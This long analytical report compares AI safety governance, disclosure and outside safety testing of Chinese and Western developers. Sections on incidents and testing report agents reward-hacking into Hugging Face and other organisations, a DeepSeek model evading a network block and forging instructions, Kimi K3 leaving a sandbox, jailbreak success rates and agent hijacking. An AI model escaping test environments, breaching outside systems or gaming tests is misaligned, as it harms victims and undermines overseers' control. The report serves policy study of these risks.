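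Unlike filing, ethics review applies to research and development, so it could cover a model that a lab never releases. But the list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that improve themselves. The list's last category might cover an agent that could break out of a test environment if officials read "safety" to include cybersecurity, which the Chinese word *anquan* allows.

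SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out that the AI measures contain no penalties of their own. They refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules are more specific, listing as offences forging an approval, starting without one, exceeding what the committee approved and obstructing a review. They provide for civil or criminal liability where another law supports it. Committee members can also face penalties for favouritism or neglect. The organisation itself is mainly responsible for investigating violations, which is a weak arrangement when its managers wanted the project to go ahead.

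### How Western AI projects meet or escape review

American ethics review depends mainly on who pays for a project and whether it studies people. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, requires an institutional review board to examine government-funded research on human subjects. Universities often apply similar procedures to other research. Training a model on public web pages usually falls outside the rule, because the researchers neither interact with anyone nor collect private information. Under the rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so a board can approve a study's treatment of its volunteers without considering how the finished model might harm other people.

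A company that funds its own research generally needs no ethics board, unless it works in a regulated field such as medicine. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their moods changed. Cornell University, whose researchers helped to analyse the results, decided that its board did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

In Europe, applicants for European Union research grants must assess the ethical issues their projects raise, including those involving AI, and the funder can require changes. Companies doing research outside these grants must follow data-protection law but have no general duty to consult an ethics committee. The EU AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. University ethics committees may also lack binding powers. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit forum revealed that University of Zurich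 researchers had secretly used AI-run accounts to test persuasion there. A faculty committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible but could not compel them to.

The differences are easier to see in four hypothetical projects.

| Project | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university tests on volunteers whether its new chatbot changes political views | Committee, then probably expert re-examination | University board | Usually a university committee |
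| A company runs the same test on its users | The same, but a filed service may skip re-examination | Usually no board | Data-protection law; usually no committee |
| A university trains a small model on public web pages | Committee, if it sees ethical risks | Usually no review | Depends on the university and funder |
| A company tests whether its agents can hack computers | Committee, if it sees ethical risks; re-examination unclear | No board | No committee; the AI Act may require safety tests |

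On paper, China's rules are the broadest, especially for companies. American and European review covers the treatment of research participants in detail but mostly leaves out the dangers of the technology itself. Some Western institutions have voluntarily tried to close that gap. Stanford University made one set of AI grants conditional on a review of the risks to society. In a survey after the first year, 58 percent of the responding researchers said the process had influenced the design of their projects. This is some evidence of an effect, though the researchers were judging their own work and the university reviewed only 41 proposals.

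### Whether Chinese committees change projects

There is no comparable evidence for AI committees in China. Geopolitechs, SESEC and AI Safety in China all describe the new measures without citing an AI project that a committee refused, stopped or altered. The AI measures are only six months old, and in May the industry ministry was still starting a pilot programme to explore how review should work, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Government-linked institutes are still planning the supporting standards. However, the 2023 rules already covered AI, so some committees have had almost three years to act.

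Biomedicine offers a discouraging precedent for the ethics review of AI projects. *Governing at speed?* (Zhang, 2026) examines the deaths of two children in institutionally authorised gene-therapy trials in Shanghai. A hospital ethics committee had approved one of the trials without seeing the final report on the treatment's safety in monkeys. After a six-year-old girl died, the committee concluded that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment, yet public recruitment continued. Foreign media exposed both deaths about a year after they occurred. Zhang finds these cases more worrying than He Jiankui's because the failure came from within established institutions.

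American gene therapy has had a similar failure. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial whose consent form did not mention that monkeys given a related treatment had died. The university disclosed his death within weeks, and the regulator later suspended its gene-therapy trials. The clearest difference from the Shanghai case is what happened after the death. Zhang suggests that political pressure to contain bad news, combined with intense scientific competition, may make failures unusually hard to disclose in China, but two cases are too few to establish that.

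Company AI committees could have the same difficulty, since they depend on their companies for staff and money. They must report each year's work to a national platform by 31 March, so their first reports under the AI measures are due in 2027. Under the rules, ministries must share registration data with one another, but they do not have to publish the committees' decisions.

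## The safety commitments of 2024 and what companies have disclosed since

In 2024, one group of AI companies signed safety commitments in Seoul and another signed in China. Both agreed to test powerful models for serious dangers and to be open about the risks. Outsiders could check these promises more easily than the decisions of an ethics committee. The two documents have similar wording, but their signatories have since published very different amounts of information.

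### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies too.

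Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a plan that ties dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards, before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company sets its own thresholds. It might decide that a model able to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon needs strong filters, limits on who can use it and better protection for its weights. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards cannot bring the risk back below it, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

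Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the effort. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' promise to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". The companies also promised to keep testing models afterwards, including by red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Singer found some wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments and thinks they directly inspired the Chinese ones.

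| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | British and South Korean governments | Think tank and industry alliance close to the industry ministry |
| Signatories | 16, one of them Chinese | 17, all Chinese; five more joined in July 2025 |
| Testing | Assess severe risks, including before release | Assess safety before release and keep testing afterwards |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Each company sets its own | None |
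| If the danger remains too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Fix weaknesses promptly; no promise to stop |
| Published safety framework | Due by February 2025 | Not promised |
| Further content | Research on using AI for global challenges | The same, plus data security, infrastructure security and open-source safeguards |

The missing thresholds are the most important difference, because a promise to test commits a company to very little unless the company also says which results would make it change its plans. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, some years after a crackdown on technology companies.

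The Chinese commitments do have a ministry's backing. The same alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to treat a voluntary pledge as advance notice of regulation, whereas a company that broke its Seoul promise risked little more than bad publicity.

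Colville suspected that "safety" in the December text meant mainly what it means in the national content standard. An update in July 2025 weakens that suspicion a little. It added a promise to assess "the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But the phrase doesn't name any particular danger, so a company could keep the promise in many ways.

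### Who published a framework

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frontier safety frameworks by June 2026, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so they had not promised to publish a framework. Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, had signed and were 16 months late. Both were well behind the American leaders.

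The published frameworks have weaknesses. The institute's reviewers complained that thresholds were rarely numerical, so outsiders have to guess what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. xAI named nobody with the authority to act on a dangerous result, and one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework with yellow and red lines as an example for developers. But according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy. Some may have unpublished policies, and one developer told Colville's group about an internal framework for agents. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication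 and hacking skills without releasing the results.

The most demanding Western promise has weakened. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and said it would pause the training of stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally.

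The rationale for Anthropic's new position is that if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the careless one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But when every company makes its restraint conditional on its rivals, each can point to another as a reason to continue. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat also narrowed the gap between the Seoul and Chinese commitments, since Seoul's promise to stop was the main difference between them.

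### Counting 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a count of the safety results that Chinese developers disclose. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. The result was available at or before launch for nine, or 1.1 percent, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

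The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, companies had presumably published something too general to count. The figures also imply that 22 of the 31 results came out after the model was already available, as did DeepSeek's safety report for *Nature*.

According to the news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety disclosures. To count, a disclosure had to contain a number or a substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful answers, resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that a company had trained or tested its model for safety did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations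 and simulated attacks, but gives no results for any particular release.

That rule makes sense, because anyone can claim to have tested a model. The treatment of variants is more debatable, because SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions. When Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, it published the weights of eight main models. A full safety report on the largest would have earned a score of 12.5 percent, for one disclosure in eight releases, while the same report from a lab with only one model would have earned 100 percent.

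There is a case for counting each version separately, since shrinking or retraining a model can weaken its safeguards, and a good result for the largest version does not prove that the smallest is safe. But readers are likely to take "3.6 percent" as a share of 857 separate frontier models. The total included 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, and it reached back to 2021, when few labs anywhere published safety results. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by these percentages, because companies name and count their versions differently.

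Disclosure looks better when counted by company. Concordia had found some published results at half of the ten leading firms. Both figures can be right, because a company that published one result for one of its 50 models would be included in Concordia's count but would barely affect SemiAnalysis's.

Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the study also does not cover whether companies tested their models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The same rules would probably lower their scores too, since Google and Meta also release models in many sizes. American companies do not publish a report for every launch either. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

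SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of hacking, biological dangers and loss of control. OpenAI's system card for o1 had covered all three in December 2024. This finding is much better evidence of a gap than the 3.6 percent figure, because it compares leading models with each other, does not depend on how one counts variants, and could be disproved by a single counterexample.

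### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared Chinese and Western companies. It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of Beijing, who graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades in each of six domains, then averaged the six results.

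| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
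| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a score of 2.28 falls just below its boundary for that grade.)

The three American leaders average 2.32. The other Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, almost the same as the three Chinese companies, which average 0.74. Being based in the West does not seem to be enough for a good score, although with only three companies in each group, a single change of grade could shift these averages noticeably.

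The Chinese companies lose more marks in some domains than in others. In "Current harms", which relies heavily on outside tests of how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba come close to OpenAI and Google and do better than Meta. All three Chinese companies fail "Risk assessment", which covers a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and the access it gives to outside testers. The reviewers found little or nothing from them to assess.

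The index's main limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it depends on public evidence, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing can look like one that doesn't test. A survey was supposed to fill some of the gaps. Z.ai returned it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, which makes it hard to trace a company's poor mark to a particular failing.

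Several indicators also favor companies that take part in Western initiatives. Three of the ten under "information sharing" concern a G7 reporting scheme, an EU code of practice and the Seoul commitments. Two others cover whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company may have honest reasons not to sign that statement.

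To reduce bias, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that, in the previous edition, the institute had credited China's binding rules on labels and incident reports with giving Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. DeepSeek's grade nevertheless fell from a D to an F between the two editions, and Z.ai's fell from a D to a D-.

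Z.ai has nevertheless done more than its Chinese rivals to engage with frontier risks. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) cites a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model and a large investment in interpretability. Both became public after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### When agents enter outside systems

A safety report describes what a company found in planned tests, but accidents are a harder test of its openness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

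OpenAI identified "reward hacking" as a main cause. Colville explains the term with a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In July the agents similarly pursued a good test result by means nobody had intended.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and in August it published a technical report. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It reported a fourth case in September. That month the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

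Colville notes that no comprehensive federal law required the American companies to tell the public. Outside pressure still played some part in their disclosures. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew, or at least said, that it was involved, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Anthropic went public two weeks later, when the industry was already discussing such failures. The episode is good evidence that American companies will explain an incident once it is known, but weaker evidence that they would disclose one nobody else had noticed.

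Chinese companies have described a milder version of the same problem in their technical papers. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that agents used the network access allowed in their test environments to look for answers outside. DeepSeek, which gave the most detail, reported that its model reached an outside website through another channel after the company had blocked access. The model also tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems.

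In September, Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 model with rivals from two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one Chinese lab, Z.ai. GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model, showed the strongest tendency to try to leave the test environment, but Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba did not measure how often these attempts succeeded. Other companies have left more out. MiniMax has written candidly about reward hacking in mathematics but not about escapes, and Moonshot did not mention that its agent tended to search outside the test environment for answers, according to Colville.

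None of these papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging an outside organisation's systems, and no independent evaluator has shown that a Chinese lab's agent has done so. It may not have happened, perhaps because the Chinese labs have less computing power and may not run hacking tests on the scale of OpenAI's. A company may also have kept an incident quiet. One developer had admitted to Colville's group that agents hacking websites was a problem, but none of the papers Colville reviewed reports it.

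### Reporting to officials and to the public

China has fairly strict rules for reporting incidents to the government. Measures issued in 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Separate emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend continuous monitoring of users' inputs and models' outputs. A national emergency plan issued in February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

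Western rules also require developers to report incidents mainly to officials. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California and New York set their own deadlines. None of these rules guarantees that the public will learn of an incident promptly, so reporting law explains little of the difference in what outsiders know about Chinese and Western companies.

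China and the West differ more in the other ways that news of an incident gets out. In the Hugging Face case, the victim spoke first, and journalists and outside investigators followed. Colville argues that disclosure by either the developer or the victim is less reliable in China, where public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. If another lab's agent damaged a Chinese company's systems, the company might tell officials but not the public.

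China's rules on software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, limit publication more directly. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may normally publish the details before a fix is available. Any government has good reason to want some delay, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help criminals. But Chinese officials learn of the flaws during the delay, and foreign governments worry that those officials could use them for spying.

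Z.ai's experience suggests how such rules affect a lab that wants to be open. It published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and claimed that all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government's permission. Nobody has shown that an official ordered the removal, and Z.ai may have acted on its lawyers' advice, but in either case its researchers had been willing to publish.

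Employees are another possible source of information. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, though Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed parts of theirs. The reviewers found no published policy at xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

A good policy does not guarantee that a company treats its employees well. Meta scored lower because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it, and the reviewers also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and Alibaba. They found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that employees there have had no problems to report or that they lacked a safe way to do so.

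### Law, position, staff and the state

Western companies publish safety frameworks partly because of new laws in California, New York and the EU. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which may explain why even xAI has one. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws applied, so legal duties cannot have been their original reason.

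Legal risk can also discourage disclosure. An American company that admits a weakness gives material to people suing it, and families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI developers. The leading American companies publish long reports anyway. A Chinese company has different worries, including its own regulator and American officials, who already accuse several Chinese labs of helping China's military. If it admits that its model can assist an attack, either government could use the admission against it.

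The companies that lead in capability also lead in disclosure, while followers in all three regions get bad grades. A company at the frontier can't rely on anyone else's tests, and part of what it sells to businesses and governments is its claim that it can handle dangerous models. Capability doesn't explain all the differences, however, since Meta and xAI have published frameworks despite trailing the leaders, while Chinese companies with models close to the frontier have not.

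A shortage of staff may help explain DeepSeek's limited disclosure, but it is a poor explanation for the group as a whole. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are among the world's largest technology companies, and publishing results that a team already has takes very little work. Alibaba has one safety team working on its Qwen models and another in its security department, yet it failed the institute's domain on risk assessment.

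The remaining explanation is that Chinese companies regard safety standards as the government's job. The institute's reviewers saw this attitude in all three Chinese companies and described it as "complete passivity" on the most extreme dangers. This may seem sensible to a Chinese company, because the state already tests chatbots before launch, and a company that set its own red lines could be bound by them while its competitors waited for the official ones. CAICT, which announced the 2024 commitments, also tests models. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and rated two high risk.

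China's binding rules do not require developers to assess the risks of a model's capabilities, according to SemiAnalysis. The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which adds that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, mainly represents the country abroad. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it does not seem equipped to test frontier models independently. Companies can therefore wait for an official standard, and the government is not close to issuing one.

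Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require safety frameworks from frontier developers. They argue that the frameworks would fit China's existing emergency system, which divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Companies would set thresholds and safeguards in the prevention stage and test capabilities regularly in the monitoring stage.

Deference to the state is the most distinctively Chinese of these explanations, and it explains the silence of the largest companies better than staffing does. It is partly a norm, but regulation has rewarded it for years, and Z.ai's list suggests that at least one lab would publish more if it felt free to. Position accounts for most of what Chinese companies have in common with Mistral. The European rules may help to distinguish between these two explanations, because they also bind Chinese developers that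 offer sufficiently powerful models in the EU. If Alibaba publishes a framework to comply with those rules while the Chinese government still doesn't ask for one, it will be hard to argue that the company's research culture had prevented it from doing so.

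## Outside tests of Chinese and American models

A company that publishes no safety results may still have a well-protected model. Outsiders can check, and open weights make this easier because anyone with enough hardware can test the model without the company's help. Testers in Beijing and Washington have found that Chinese models refuse harmful requests less reliably than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. There is much less evidence that they do worse than other American companies' models.

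### From harmful requests to a score

Most safety scores come from sending a model a list of requests it ought to refuse, such as one for help with a cyberattack. A grader, often another AI model, marks each answer as a refusal or as help, and the score is the share of requests the model refuses. Testers may then repeat the test with published "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

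The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses only 30 requests in its test of malicious hacking, so a gap of a few points between two models means very little. A model that refuses 27 of the 30 requests scores 90 percent. If it complied with two more, its score would fall to 83 percent.

The score also depends on the tester's choices. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one, which is harsher than averaging over all 30. The biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A model that gives confident but wrong instructions can therefore score as badly as one that gives useful ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the Chinese filing tests also include questions that a chatbot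 must answer.

### The model and the service around it

A company that runs a chatbot on its website can add safeguards that aren't part of the model's weights. It can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious behavior and close accounts. Suppose a model without these safeguards helps with 20 of 100 harmful requests, and the company's filters catch 15 of those answers. A tester who uses the website will report a failure rate of 5 percent, while one who downloads the weights will report 20 percent.

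Both figures are correct. The lower one describes the risk from ordinary customers, and the higher one the risk from someone who runs a private copy. Twenty percent is a minimum for private copies, since people who have the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Labenz told Cognitive Revolution listeners that American debates tend to start from this worst case, while Chinese regulation applies to the service. The Chinese approach is based on the assumption that few people can run a trillion-parameter model at home, which is reasonable for a troubled teenager but not for a criminal group that can rent servers.

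CAISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters, and it warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. This method fairly compares what an attacker could get from each company, because nobody can download Claude, but it favors the American companies if used to compare how carefully each company trained its models.

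### Concordia's monitor

Concordia AI, the Beijing group that also counts safety papers, runs the broadest comparison by a Chinese tester. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, compared models from 15 developers in several countries on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. By the summer of 2026, Concordia was comparing 47 models and had added manipulation as a fifth danger.

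Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them in a risk index. A simplified version shows how this works. Multiply a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests that it fails to refuse:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 80 × 0.10 = 8 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 × 0.40 = 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 × 0.80 = 16 |

Model C has by far the worst safeguards, but it looks less risky than B because it has less knowledge that could be used to do harm. A lab behind the frontier can therefore get a respectable risk index without much safety work, so the safety score is the better guide to a lab's conduct.

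Concordia summarised the first report in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index on record had risen 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The risk indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The sharpest rises were for loss of control in xAI's Grok and for biology in Tencent's Hunyuan.

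In one test using 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40 percent of models scored above 80, and a fifth scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families always stayed above 80. Concordia also ran two sets of harmful biology questions. On one, 40 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions. On the other, only 15 percent did, and about a third refused fewer than one in five. The results on biological safeguards could therefore look mildly worrying or alarming, depending on the question set. These figures combine Chinese and foreign models, so they reflect a problem across the industry.

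Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones on safety overall, but notably worse in biology. This matters for any comparison of the two countries, because open weights are much more common among the leading Chinese models than among the leading American ones.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its monitor is weakest at measuring loss-of-control risk, for which it relies partly on a test of honesty. Only four models scored above 80 on that test, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia regards honesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model could misreport what it is doing, but a model that lies in a test may never try to escape human control.

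### Chinese tests of Chinese models

In 2025, CAICT tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as controllable. The results are unflattering to an industry that CAICT's parent ministry promotes. But CAICT tested no American models, so its ratings cannot show whether Chinese ones are less safe. The tests also covered only code-writing, and a model that does badly at it may still respond safely to questions about chemistry.

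CAICT changed how it chose models for its 2026 tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a bad grade can choose not to register, so the 2026 results could look better than those of 2025 even if the models had not improved.

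Chinese companies have started testing each other's models too. The safety firm Fangcun AI found large improvements in DeepSeek's version 4.1 over earlier versions, with results close or equal to those of leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. It also found that the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. The favorable results need independent confirmation, because Fangcun develops safety products and Global Times is a state-run newspaper with reason to welcome good news about DeepSeek.

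### American and British government tests

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to be hijacked, meaning that they obeyed malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. No later result shows such a wide gap between Chinese and American models.

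CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was much more mixed:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Ten tasks in which an agent develops a software exploit | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese ones |
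| 31 published attacks that try to hijack an agent | None succeeded |
| New hijacking attacks that CAISI adapted to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones |

The first two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the requests differed. The 30 questions had a clearly criminal purpose, while developing an exploit is also routine work for people who defend computer systems. A model that screens requests mainly by their wording will refuse questions like those 30 but help develop an exploit.

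CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mostly measured what the model could do, with the American models' filters switched off so that refusals would not hide their abilities. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and never gained full control of the target. The strongest models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 cases.

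The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best performers had completed it six and seven times out of ten. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a real company would be harder to break into.

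Kimi K3 was therefore less capable of carrying out an attack than the leading American models, but its safeguards, which Moonshot later tightened, blocked none of its attempts at these offensive tasks. A weaker model that attempts such tasks may help a criminal more than a stronger one whose filters block them.

Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on the Chrome test in the joint report, but CAISI had given it 21.4 percent on the same test two weeks earlier.

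In August the American firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had left a test environment built with the British institute's free software and reached the public internet. The British government did not run the test. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the model did not try to breach other companies' websites. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports a dispute over the model's behavior and the environment's setup.

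### The American field without OpenAI and Anthropic

Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the reported American advantage over China in safety. He cites Concordia's monitor and the work of Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit that tests how well models resist jailbreaks.

| Test | OpenAI and Anthropic | Other American companies | Chinese companies |
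|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia, jailbreaks, 2025 | Always above 80 | Every family fell below 80 at least once | Every family fell below 80 at least once |
| Concordia, change in risk over a year | Low and stable | Grok rose sharply for loss of control | Hunyuan rose sharply for biology; three other families rose, then fell |
| FAR.AI, jailbreaks, 2026 | Hardest to break | Gemini and Grok easier | Easier still |
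| CAISI, biology questions, 2026 | Answered the fewest | Not tested | Answered more; GLM-5.2 did best |

Other testers have also found wide differences among American models. In November 2026 Gray Swan, an American testing company, reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 percent chance of succeeding with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both rates are low, but Google's is about four times as high.

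A benchmark from Beijing produced a larger gap in early 2026. Jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude but succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a summary of the research on the blog Intelligibberish. Llama had refused nearly all of the testers' direct requests. It is a closer match for DeepSeek than Claude is because its weights are public, and its safeguards were also easy to get around.

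These results support most of Labenz's claim. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 compared them with American models from only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 8 percent figure from 2025 describes two unusually careful companies and may be a poor guide to Meta or xAI. The Future of Life Institute's grades also suggest this, with Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI.

But FAR.AI's ranking still puts the Chinese models behind Gemini and Grok, so removing the two leaders narrows the gap without closing it. The remaining gap is hard to measure. Concordia's published summary gives trends and cut-off points for the other companies, and a precise figure would require their scores on the same requests, with filters either all on or all off.

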